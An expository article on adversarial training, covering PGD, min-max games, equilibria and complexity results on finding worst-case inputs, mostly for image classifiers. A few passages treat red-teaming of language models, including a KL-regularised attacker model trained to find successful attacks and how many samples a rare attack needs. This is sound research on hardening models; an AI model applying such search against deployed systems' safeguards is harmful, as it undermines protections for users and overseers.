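# Adversarial training for finding worst-case inputs: why the search for a best response is hard and how training is stabilised

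## The learner, the adversary and the best response

Adversarial training is a machine-learning method for making a model behave well on the inputs it handles worst. An adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the model, or learner, trains on those inputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and have since applied it to simulated driving, games and language models. The search is the method's weak point because the learner can train only on failures the adversary finds, and computing the worst input exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network of realistic size.

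### One image, slightly changed

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each possible label. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until the right label tends to score highest. In the simplest kind of classifier, the score for "seven" is a weighted sum of the pixels, of which a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784. Suppose every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and an adversary can change each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the adversary changes every pixel by the full 0.25 but chooses the signs at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.35. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score rises by 9.8, though a person would still read the same digit.

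Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and the method moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss. A network that misread about 1 per cent of ordinary test digits misread 89.4 per cent of the altered ones. Training on an equal mix of ordinary and altered images reduced the second figure to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise. The learner therefore needs inputs chosen to raise its loss, and finding them requires a search.

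That work reduced the computation needed for adversarial training enough to make it practical. In the same year, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a game between two neural networks, one producing fake images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. Three years later, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and defence in a single optimisation problem, of a type that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and trained models against a stronger search. Their formula is still standard. Gonçalves et al. (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, use it unchanged and call adversarial training the most widely used way of making a model robust.

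### The min-max problem

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

In the formula, $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the learner's parameters and $L$ the loss. In the inner search, $\theta$ stays fixed while the adversary looks for the change $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that makes the loss as high as possible. The image $x+\delta$ at that maximum is the worst-case input. Outer training then chooses $\theta$ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses over the images in the data, which is written $\mathbb{E}$.

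For images, $S$ is usually a box, meaning that no pixel may change by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The box roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that it must be small enough for the correct label to stay the same throughout; otherwise the adversary could win by turning a seven into a one. They also note that the search covers only inputs near images from the data, so even a perfect solution gives no guarantee about inputs elsewhere.

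### One round with projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard inner search. It is called descent, even though the adversary increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues used PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With colour values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 8, one round of their training goes as follows.

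1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and freeze the learner's parameters.
2. Start from a random point in the box around each image, so that every colour value begins somewhere between 8 below and 8 above the original.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Add 2 to each value where the gradient is positive and subtract 2 where it is negative.
4. Bring any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original back to the edge of the box. This is the projection. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has made seven moves.
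5. Unfreeze the parameters and take one ordinary training step that lowers the loss on the altered images.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. The fast gradient sign method amounts to a single such step. Seven steps need seven gradient computations on top of the one that ordinary training needs, and *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes the entire extra cost of adversarial training to this search. Even then the climb may end on a local peak while a higher one lies elsewhere in the box, and finding the highest is computationally hard in general.

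Step 5 rests on Danskin's theorem (1967). Under suitable conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function at the point that attains it. The learner can therefore treat the worst-case input as an ordinary training example, provided it is the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, because the search is inexact, though the method has generally worked well in practice.

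A toy problem shows what can go wrong when the adversary misses the worst input. The learner has one parameter $\theta$, the adversary chooses $x$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $\theta x$. The learner's best choice is $\theta = 0$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5. The worst $x$ is then 1, and because the slope of the loss in $\theta$ equals $x$, the learner correctly lowers $\theta$. If the adversary stops at $x = 0$, the slope is zero and $\theta$ does not change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of this stall. If the adversary ends at $x = -1$, the slope has the wrong sign and the learner raises $\theta$. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same reversal in networks and shows how it can trap training in a cycle.

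Even with an exact search, an update can increase the worst-case loss. If the learner takes a step of 1.2 from 0.5, it lands at −0.7, where the worst input has flipped to $x = -1$ and the loss has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes the general point that an update computed at the true worst input can leave the learner less robust, because the updated learner has a new worst input.

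### A network as the adversary

PGD starts afresh on every image. The alternative is to train a second network, with weights $\phi$, that takes an image and outputs a change $g_\phi(x)$. The inner search then runs over $\phi$:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\theta,\ x_i+g_\phi(x_i),\ y_i\big)$$

Jiang and colleagues built adversaries of this kind. The last layer of their network keeps its output inside the allowed box. In one version the adversary receives only the image, in another it also receives the gradient that PGD would use, and a third mimics two gradient steps. The network uses the same weights for every image, so it can learn patterns that work on many of them, and once trained it produces an adversarial input without many steps of gradient ascent.

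The attack network uses one set of weights $\phi$ for all $n$ images, so the maximum over $\phi$ can never exceed the average of the separate maxima, and it is lower whenever the network cannot produce the best change for every image. Training $\phi$ is also a non-convex problem, so gradient steps can end at a local optimum. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) deliberately accepts the restriction to a single network, arguing that unrestricted attacks are strong but do not generalise. The error rates from its attack network and its gradient attacks differed enough that the paper treats them as separate classes, which is a reason not to assume that resistance to one implies resistance to the other.

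Designers must also decide how long to train the adversary before updating the learner again. In a generative adversarial network, the learner is the generator, which makes fake images, and the adversary is the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is real. In theory, the discriminator's ideal output for an image $x$ is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, the real images' share of the total probability at that point. Nobody can evaluate this for photographs, so a network has to approximate it. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training the discriminator to completion each time took too much computation, so they alternated $k$ discriminator steps with one generator step, using $k=1$ in their experiments. This schedule keeps the discriminator near its best only if the generator changes slowly.

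*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies the same alternation to driving. The adversary steers the surrounding traffic, constrained to stay close to natural behaviour. Training updates the adversary against a fixed driving policy, then the policy against the fixed adversary. The search is even harder for language models because text is discrete, so a word can't be changed by a small amount. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judged that automatic search over text is close to random search and that human experts often find the best attacks.

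### Best responses and equilibria

The min-max problem is a zero-sum game because the adversary gains exactly what the learner loses. We can define the terms using a small game in which the learner guards the left or the right and the adversary strikes left or right. The learner loses 1 if the adversary strikes the unguarded side and 0 otherwise.

A **best response** is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If the learner guards the left 80 per cent of the time, the adversary's best response is to always strike right, which gives the learner an average loss of 0.8. A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In this game, both players choose sides by a fair coin at equilibrium, and the average loss is 0.5.

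**Exploitability** is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the same strategy. Suppose the learner guards the left 80 per cent of the time and the adversary picks a side by tossing a coin. The loss is 0.5. The adversary could raise it to 0.8 and the learner could not lower it, so exploitability is 0.3. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses this measure because it is never negative and is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

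In a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other then plays a best response. In the min-max formula, the learner leads by fixing its parameters, which the adversary then attacks. A learner that commits to guarding one side loses 1, while one that commits to choosing a side by coin flip loses 0.5, the same as at the Nash equilibrium. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the Stackelberg and Nash solutions always coincide in two-player zero-sum games when players may randomise. A single trained network that does not randomise resembles the guard who has picked a side, so the order of moves can matter for it.

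The two equilibria also come apart when the adversary pursues something other than the learner's loss, for instance because its designers reward it for natural-looking inputs as well. Conitzer's example has these payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player prefers Up whatever the column player does, so the column player chooses Left and each gets 1, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 2. The pair Down and Right has an exploitability of 1, because the row player could get 3 by switching to Up. The commitment helps only because it prevents that switch. The row player can get close to 2.5 by committing to a random mix that plays Down slightly more than half the time. At exactly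 half, the column player is indifferent. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates the standard definition, which breaks the tie in favour of the leader, here the row player, who then gets 2.5. In games like this, driving exploitability to zero and finding the best commitment are different goals.

### What a failed search proves

The adversarial loss and exploitability both contain a maximum, and a practical search returns a value at or below that maximum. Uesato and colleagues write $L$ for the true adversarial loss and $\hat{L}$ for the loss that a particular adversary achieves. Since $\hat{L} \le L$, a learner looks at least as robust as it is. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whereas the error rate on an ordinary test set can be above or below the true error rate.

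A stronger search lowers the upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, as results from Mądry and colleagues show. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1 per cent against the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 per cent against twenty. The drop can be far larger. The measured accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence tested on the same kind of images, fell from 75 per cent to below 10 per cent when Uesato and colleagues attacked it with a search that does not rely on the model's own gradients. Some learners have gradients that are a poor guide for the adversary's search, a condition known as gradient masking, and a failed search is then only weak evidence that the learner is robust. Only a certificate, a proof that no allowed input exceeds a stated loss, sets an upper limit on the worst-case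 loss.

A single example from the adversary is enough to prove that the learner can fail, provided the input lies in the allowed set and the output is correctly judged a failure. Anyone can check whether a digit was misread, but a language model's output is often judged by another language model. Rando and colleagues note that many such judges classify any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless.

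### Three faults

When adversarial training produces a fragile learner, the search may have missed the worst inputs. Researchers can test for this by freezing the learner and attacking it with more steps, more starting points or a different kind of search. If accuracy falls below its level under the original attack, the original adversary was too weak.

Joint training can also be unstable, even if the adversary always moves in the direction that increases the loss. In the game with loss $\theta x$, two players who follow their gradients at the same time circle the equilibrium without settling, because the adversary has to learn a new response whenever $\theta$ changes sign. Martin and Sandholm use this game to show why a small change in one player can require a large change in the other. A weak search can also cause cycles, so the cause can't be identified from a cycling training curve alone.

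The allowed set can also be wrong. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy when each pixel could move by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any allowance above 0.5 lets an adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could reach that accuracy against a competent search. The set was too large to be meaningful, and the one-step attack used in the evaluation was too weak to expose the problem. A set can also be too small. Rando and colleagues write that passing the test inside the pixel box was always necessary for robustness but never sufficient. They see no natural boundary for language models. If every input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, then so does a request to repeat a harmful passage word for word, which reveals no new weakness. A stronger search cannot settle where the boundary should lie, because the boundary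 is chosen before the search begins.

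## Theorems on how hard it is to find the worst input

For a linear classifier, the adversary can calculate the worst-case input directly. Adding one layer of non-linear units makes this task NP-hard. The joint problem, in which the learner and adversary optimise against each other, is hard even if both accept a local solution. These theorems concern the hardest possible cases, which may be very different from the networks people train.

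### A linear classifier

Take two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a classifier with score $w\cdot x+b$. It is right when the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive. If the adversary adds a change $\delta$ and may move each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin becomes

$$y(w\cdot x+b)+\sum_i y\,w_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each coordinate of $\delta$ appears in only one term of the sum, so the adversary can minimise the terms one at a time. The lowest value of term $i$ is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, at $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$. The worst-case margin is therefore

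$$y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| .$$

In the digit example, with 784 weights of size 0.05 and a budget of 0.25, the lost margin is 9.8. A single step of the fast gradient sign method finds this best response exactly, and the same change is the worst one for every image with the same label. The learner can train without an adversary by subtracting $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ from each margin and minimising an ordinary loss. With the usual logistic loss the problem stays convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

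Closed forms also exist for some other limits on the adversary. In strategic classification, people alter their own data to get a favourable decision, such as a loan, and each alteration has a cost. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) notes that the best response has a closed form for a linear classifier with a squared Euclidean cost, but is generally intractable for non-linear classifiers. Gradient search can be a poor substitute. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) tested two searches against a small non-linear network on loan data. Gradient ascent found a worthwhile alteration that changed the decision for 26.6 per cent of the data points, while a search that treated the cost limit as an explicit constraint found one for 79.8 per cent. Every success was checked against the real classifier and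 cost, so gradient ascent had failed on most of the points where a worthwhile alteration existed.

### ReLU networks and the 2ⁿ pieces

Most networks alternate weighted sums with a non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$. A ReLU unit passes a positive $z$ unchanged (the unit is active) and replaces a negative one with zero (inactive). Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear, and finding the lowest margin among the inputs that produce this pattern is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ patterns, and the worst-case input may produce any of them.

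Two units are enough to trap a gradient search. Suppose the adversary chooses a number $\delta$ between −1 and 1 and wants to maximise

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-\delta)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-0.5).$$

From a start below 0, gradient ascent climbs to $\delta=-1$, where the value is 1. Between 0 and 0.5 both units are inactive, so the gradient is zero and the search doesn't move. The search reaches the true maximum of 1.5 at $\delta=1$ only from a start above 0.5, so a start chosen uniformly at random succeeds one time in four. Checking every pattern of active and inactive units would guarantee finding the maximum, and here there are only three patterns because the two units are never active together. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLU units each in *Reluplex*, and such networks allow up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

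Katz and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that any algorithm can avoid the enumeration on every network. They argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities while its output satisfies another. For example, one might ask whether the network scores any image in a given box higher as a one than as a seven. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly, but an algorithm that always quickly found a suitable input, or established that none exists, would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no such algorithm exists.

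In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) set out to repair gaps in the proof published by Katz and colleagues. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network and requires every input to be close to 0 (false) or 1 (true). Katz and colleagues used a small subnetwork to enforce this, but every input between 0 and 1 passes its check, including 0.5. Sälzer and Lange replaced the subnetwork with one that works and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

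The construction in the extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), amounts to an inner search over a box. The puzzle, known as 3SAT, has $k$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true. The network takes an input $x$ with $k$ coordinates between 0 and 1 and computes

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s_j(x)),$$

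where $s_j$ adds up the three parts of clause $j$. For "A or B or not C" it is $a+b+(1-c)$. Two ReLU units produce each absolute value, so the hidden layer has $2k+m$ units. Each absolute value is at most ½, and reaches ½ only at 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts nothing if it is true and 1 if all three of its parts are false. The output therefore reaches $k/2$ if and only if the puzzle has a solution. An adversary that could always find the maximum over the box, which is the set of changes of at most 0.5 to a uniform grey image, could solve every 3SAT puzzle.

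The same formula shows how a gradient search gets stuck. Suppose the input is a corner of the box, with every variable equal to zero or one, and exactly one clause fails. The output is then $k/2-1$, which is 1 below the maximum. If the adversary moves a variable of the failed clause inwards by a small amount $t$, the penalty and the variable's absolute-value term both fall by $t$, so the output doesn't change. Moving any other variable lowers the output. No small step therefore raises the output, and reaching the maximum may require changing many variables at once.

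Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is in NP, using a different argument from Katz and colleagues, who had not shown that a suitable input can always be written down compactly. Listing which ReLU units are active is enough, because the input can then be found by linear programming. The running time grows exponentially only with the number of ReLU units, so the problem takes polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs the network has.

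Even finding an approximate answer can be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers the smallest change that makes a ReLU network misclassify a given input, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $0.99\ln n$ of the true minimum, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons the factor is about nine. The theorem is about the total change, so it does not directly cover the per-pixel budget.

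### How many restarts are enough

The usual remedy for local peaks is to run the inner search from many random starting points and keep the best result. If a fraction $p$ of starts leads to the worst region, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent starts finds it is $1-(1-p)^N$. In the two-unit example $p$ is ¼, and 11 starts give a 95 per cent chance. If the region attracts one start in 1,000, the adversary needs

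$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995 .$$

About $3/p$ starts give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, where $p$ is the chance that a single start does. If $p$ is 0.001, that means 3,000 starts. With seven steps of PGD per start, these require 21,000 gradient computations for one image, and more than a billion for one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Nobody knows $p$ in advance. If 3,000 starts have found nothing, a region that attracts one start in 1,000 probably isn't there, but a region that attracts one in 100,000 would be missed 97 per cent of the time. The fraction can also shrink exponentially with the number of coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. If a start must fall in the correct half of the range in each of just 20 coordinates, about one in a million does, and the adversary needs about three million starts.

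### An adversary that chooses a distribution

An attacker that is a language model does not output one input. It defines a probability distribution $\pi$ over texts, and designers usually train it to earn a reward $r(a)$ for each attack $a$ while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that its attacks remain fluent. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and a number $\beta$ sets its price. Against a fixed defender, the attacker's best response maximises

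$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $r(a)=\beta\ln\big(\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)+\beta\ln Z$ into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best response is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference probability of each text multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. The objective is concave in $\pi$, so it has no local maxima below the global one.

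Producing $\pi^*$ is still hard. The attacker is a neural network, so the search over its weights is non-convex, and there may be no weights that reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly. Computing $Z$ directly would mean summing over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. In practice the attacker has to learn from samples, which can miss the attacks that matter most.

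Suppose a single attack succeeds, with reward 1, every other text earns 0, and the reference model writes the successful text one time in a million. At $\beta=0.1$ the attack's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the best response gives it 2 per cent of the probability. At $\beta=0.05$ the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the attack gets 99.8 per cent. It gets half near $\beta=0.072$. A modest change in the KL coefficient therefore decides whether the ideal attacker uses this attack rarely or almost always. But an attacker that starts as a copy of the reference model and draws 100,000 samples has a 90 per cent chance of never producing it. Every reward is then 0, and training has nothing to reinforce. A 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes about three million samples.

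### Which gradient the learner should follow

Suppose the adversary does find a worst-case input. The learner then takes a gradient step on it, and Danskin's theorem is the usual justification. Write $\Phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss. If $S$ is closed and bounded, and $L$ and its gradient in $\theta$ are continuous, then the rate at which $\Phi$ changes as the learner moves in a direction $d$ is

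$$\Phi'(\theta;d)=\max_{\delta^*}\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)\cdot d,$$

where the maximum runs over all the worst-case inputs $\delta^*$. If there is only one, $\Phi$ has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of the loss at that input. If several inputs tie, the learner has to lower the loss on all of them at once, and the gradient at one of them may not do so.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the common reading of the theorem, that any worst-case input gives a direction that lowers $\Phi$. A learner with two parameters is enough to reproduce the problem. Let the loss be $\theta_1+2\theta_2x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta=(1,0)$ every $x$ gives a loss of 1, so every $x$ is a worst-case input. Suppose the adversary returns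 $x=1$, where the gradient is $(1,2)$. With a step size of 0.1 the learner moves to $(0.9,-0.2)$, and the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.3, because the worst input is now $x=-1$. With step size $t$ the worst-case loss rises by $3t$, so a smaller step does not help. Averaging the gradients at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ instead gives $(1,0)$, which moves the learner to $(0.9,0)$ and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.9.

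Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but near-ties cause the same trouble when the search is inexact. At $\theta=(1,\,0.001)$ the only worst-case input is $x=1$, with a loss of 1.002. A search that returned $x=-1$ would give a loss of 0.998, only 0.4 per cent too low. But the gradient at $x=-1$ is $(1,-2)$, and a descent step using it raises the worst-case loss. A search can therefore come very close to the maximum loss and still produce a gradient that makes the learner less robust. Combining the gradients from several different strong attacks on the same image gives some protection against this.

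### Local solutions for both players

In ordinary minimisation, practitioners settle for a stationary point instead of the global optimum. At such a point, no small step improves the loss by more than a tolerance $\tau$, and gradient descent finds one in a number of steps proportional to $1/\tau^2$. The adversary can do the same with the learner held fixed. For both players together, the goal is a pair $(\theta,\delta)$ at which neither can gain more than $\tau$, to first order, by moving alone. Such a pair always exists for a smooth loss and bounded convex sets of choices, but finding one is much harder than finding a stationary point for one player.

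Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete if the constraints are coupled, meaning that one player's choice limits what the other may choose. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but one that may be hard to find. Its model problem uses a graph with exponentially many nodes, each with at most one edge in and one edge out. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of a line or another start. The line must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Computing a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is one of the hardest problems in PPAD and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) gives a simpler proof and shows that coupled constraints make the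 problem PPAD-hard even for a bilinear objective, one that is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.

Adversarial training has separate constraints, since the pixel box does not depend on the learner's parameters, so the 2021 theorem left its case open. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) largely closed it in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard when each player chooses $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, even if $1/\tau$ and the constants that bound the loss and its slopes grow only polynomially with $d$.

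Earlier proofs used the coupling to keep the players' choices $x$ and $y$ nearly equal, which made unwanted terms in the gradients negligible. Separate constraints can't force this, and in a zero-sum game, rewarding one player for matching the other rewards the other for moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead use the distance between $x$ and $y$ to encode bits. They build a circuit of logic gates and give each node its own block of $x$ and $y$ variables, which stands for 1 if the two are far apart and 0 if they are close. Any stationary point then gives a solution to one of two PPAD-hard problems. If all the gates work, the point encodes a solution to a circuit problem. Otherwise, some block has collapsed to $x\approx y$ where it should not have, and the collapsed values solve the other problem.

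Three later papers narrowed the room for exceptions:

| Work (2026) | Setting with separate constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* | The algorithm sees only the loss and its gradient at points it chooses | The number of points grows exponentially with $d$, even if $\tau$ shrinks only polynomially |
| Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* | The loss is a quadratic polynomial and each variable appears in at most three terms | PPAD-hard |
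| Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* | Each player chooses a single number | Hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD; deterministic algorithms need on the order of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ queries |

The exponential query bound holds without any conjecture such as PPAD ≠ P, even for an algorithm with unlimited computing time between queries. It applies to methods that learn about the loss only by evaluating it, as gradient methods do. It does not apply to an algorithm that inspects the network's weights, but the PPAD-hardness result still does. The single-number result concerns high precision. A fine grid over the square finds a rough solution easily, but the computation needed for a precise one grows tenfold whenever the tolerance shrinks a hundredfold, whereas a fast algorithm would need only a little more for each extra digit.

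Some cases remain tractable. If the loss is convex for the learner and concave for the adversary, efficient algorithms find a global solution. If it is concave for the adversary only, finding a local solution takes a number of steps polynomial in $d$ and $1/\tau$, because every local maximum of the inner search is also global. The problem becomes hard when the loss is neither convex for the learner nor concave for the adversary. Bernasconi and Castiglioni attribute the contrast with minimisation to the lack of a potential, a quantity that falls with every step. In gradient descent, the loss is the potential. When one player lowers the loss and the other raises it, no comparable quantity measures progress, which is also why joint training can cycle.

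### Robustness to a named search

Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, start from the fact that a real adversary can't compute the maximum either. It runs some algorithm for a limited number of steps. They therefore replace the maximum over all inputs with a maximum over the outputs of $k$ known search algorithms $A_1,\dots,A_k$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{i\le k}\ L(\theta,A_i(\theta)).$$

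The list can include one algorithm run from several random starts. The learner evaluates each search, picks the strongest result and takes a step along

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,A_i(\theta))+DA_i(\theta)\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta,A_i(\theta)),$$

where $DA_i$ describes how the search's output shifts when the learner's parameters change. At an exact maximum inside the allowed set, $\nabla_\delta L$ is zero, the second term disappears and Danskin's gradient remains. For a search that stops early, the second term matters. Take the game with loss $\theta x$ and an adversary that makes one gradient step from $x=0$ with step size 0.5. It ends at $x=0.5\theta$, so the learner's actual loss is $0.5\theta^2$, with slope $\theta$. Standard adversarial training treats $x$ as fixed and computes a slope of $0.5\theta$, half the true value. In strategic classification the second term can remain even when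 the response is exact, since people maximise their own benefit and not the learner's loss, and Geary and colleagues derive a formula for it.

With this substitution, Fiez and colleagues can prove guarantees that are impossible for the general problem. Their method reaches an approximately stationary point in a number of gradient computations proportional to $1/\tau^4$, and it makes steady progress on average, so it cannot cycle. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that the result of each search varies smoothly with $\theta$. Plain gradient ascent on a smooth loss meets both assumptions. PGD with signed steps does not, because a sign can flip abruptly. The loss of a ReLU network is not smooth either, because its slope jumps wherever a unit switches on.

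The guarantee also weakens as the search gets longer. If $\eta$ is the adversary's step size and $H$ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change, a small change in $\theta$ can move the output of a $T$-step search by up to $(1+\eta H)^T$ times as much. With $\eta H=0.1$, this factor is about 2 after seven steps, 45 after forty and 190 million after two hundred. The bound on training time grows with it. The guarantee covers only the searches on the list, not an attacker with a different algorithm or a much larger budget. Fiez and colleagues tested the method on small conceptual examples and left large networks to later work.

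### Ordinary networks

A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, and a few very unusual instances are enough to prove it. Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction in the PPAD proof uses more than $10^{19}$ copies of each block of variables and a tolerance below $10^{-42}$, because a proof of this kind does not require small constants. Nobody would train such a system or ask for such precision. Sälzer and Lange point out that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for NP-hardness, such as one hidden layer and weights of both signs. Practical networks therefore belong to a class that contains hard cases, but this does not show that they are hard cases themselves.

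Katz and colleagues supplied evidence that some trained networks are not as hard to verify as the worst case. Their algorithm postpones deciding whether each unit is active or inactive, and often doesn't need to decide at all. They used it to prove several safety properties of the 300-unit collision-avoidance networks, for which listing all $2^{300}$ patterns would have been infeasible. Exact verifiers of this kind work on small networks, and no theorem here gives the size at which they must fail. The theorems also don't predict how often PGD misses the worst input on a trained image classifier. That depends on the shape of the loss that training produces, which only experiments can measure.

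Hardness is also less of an obstacle for an attacker, who needs to find only one failure, not the worst one, than for a designer, who has to account for every input in the box. The NP-hardness results imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the designer's problem in every case unless P = NP.

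## Why joint training cycles, and what steadies it

When the learner and the adversary both follow their gradients, each player's update changes the problem the other is solving. In the simplest zero-sum game, the gradients point around the equilibrium rather than towards it, so the players circle it or spiral away. Most stabilisers add a pull towards the equilibrium. Their guarantees cover only simple games or a small region around an equilibrium, and the learner may still have a high worst-case loss even when training settles.

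### The game xy in numbers

Take the earlier game with loss $\theta x$, remove the limits on the adversary and rename the numbers. The learner chooses $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)=xy$, and the adversary chooses $y$ to maximise it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the update is

$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x .$$

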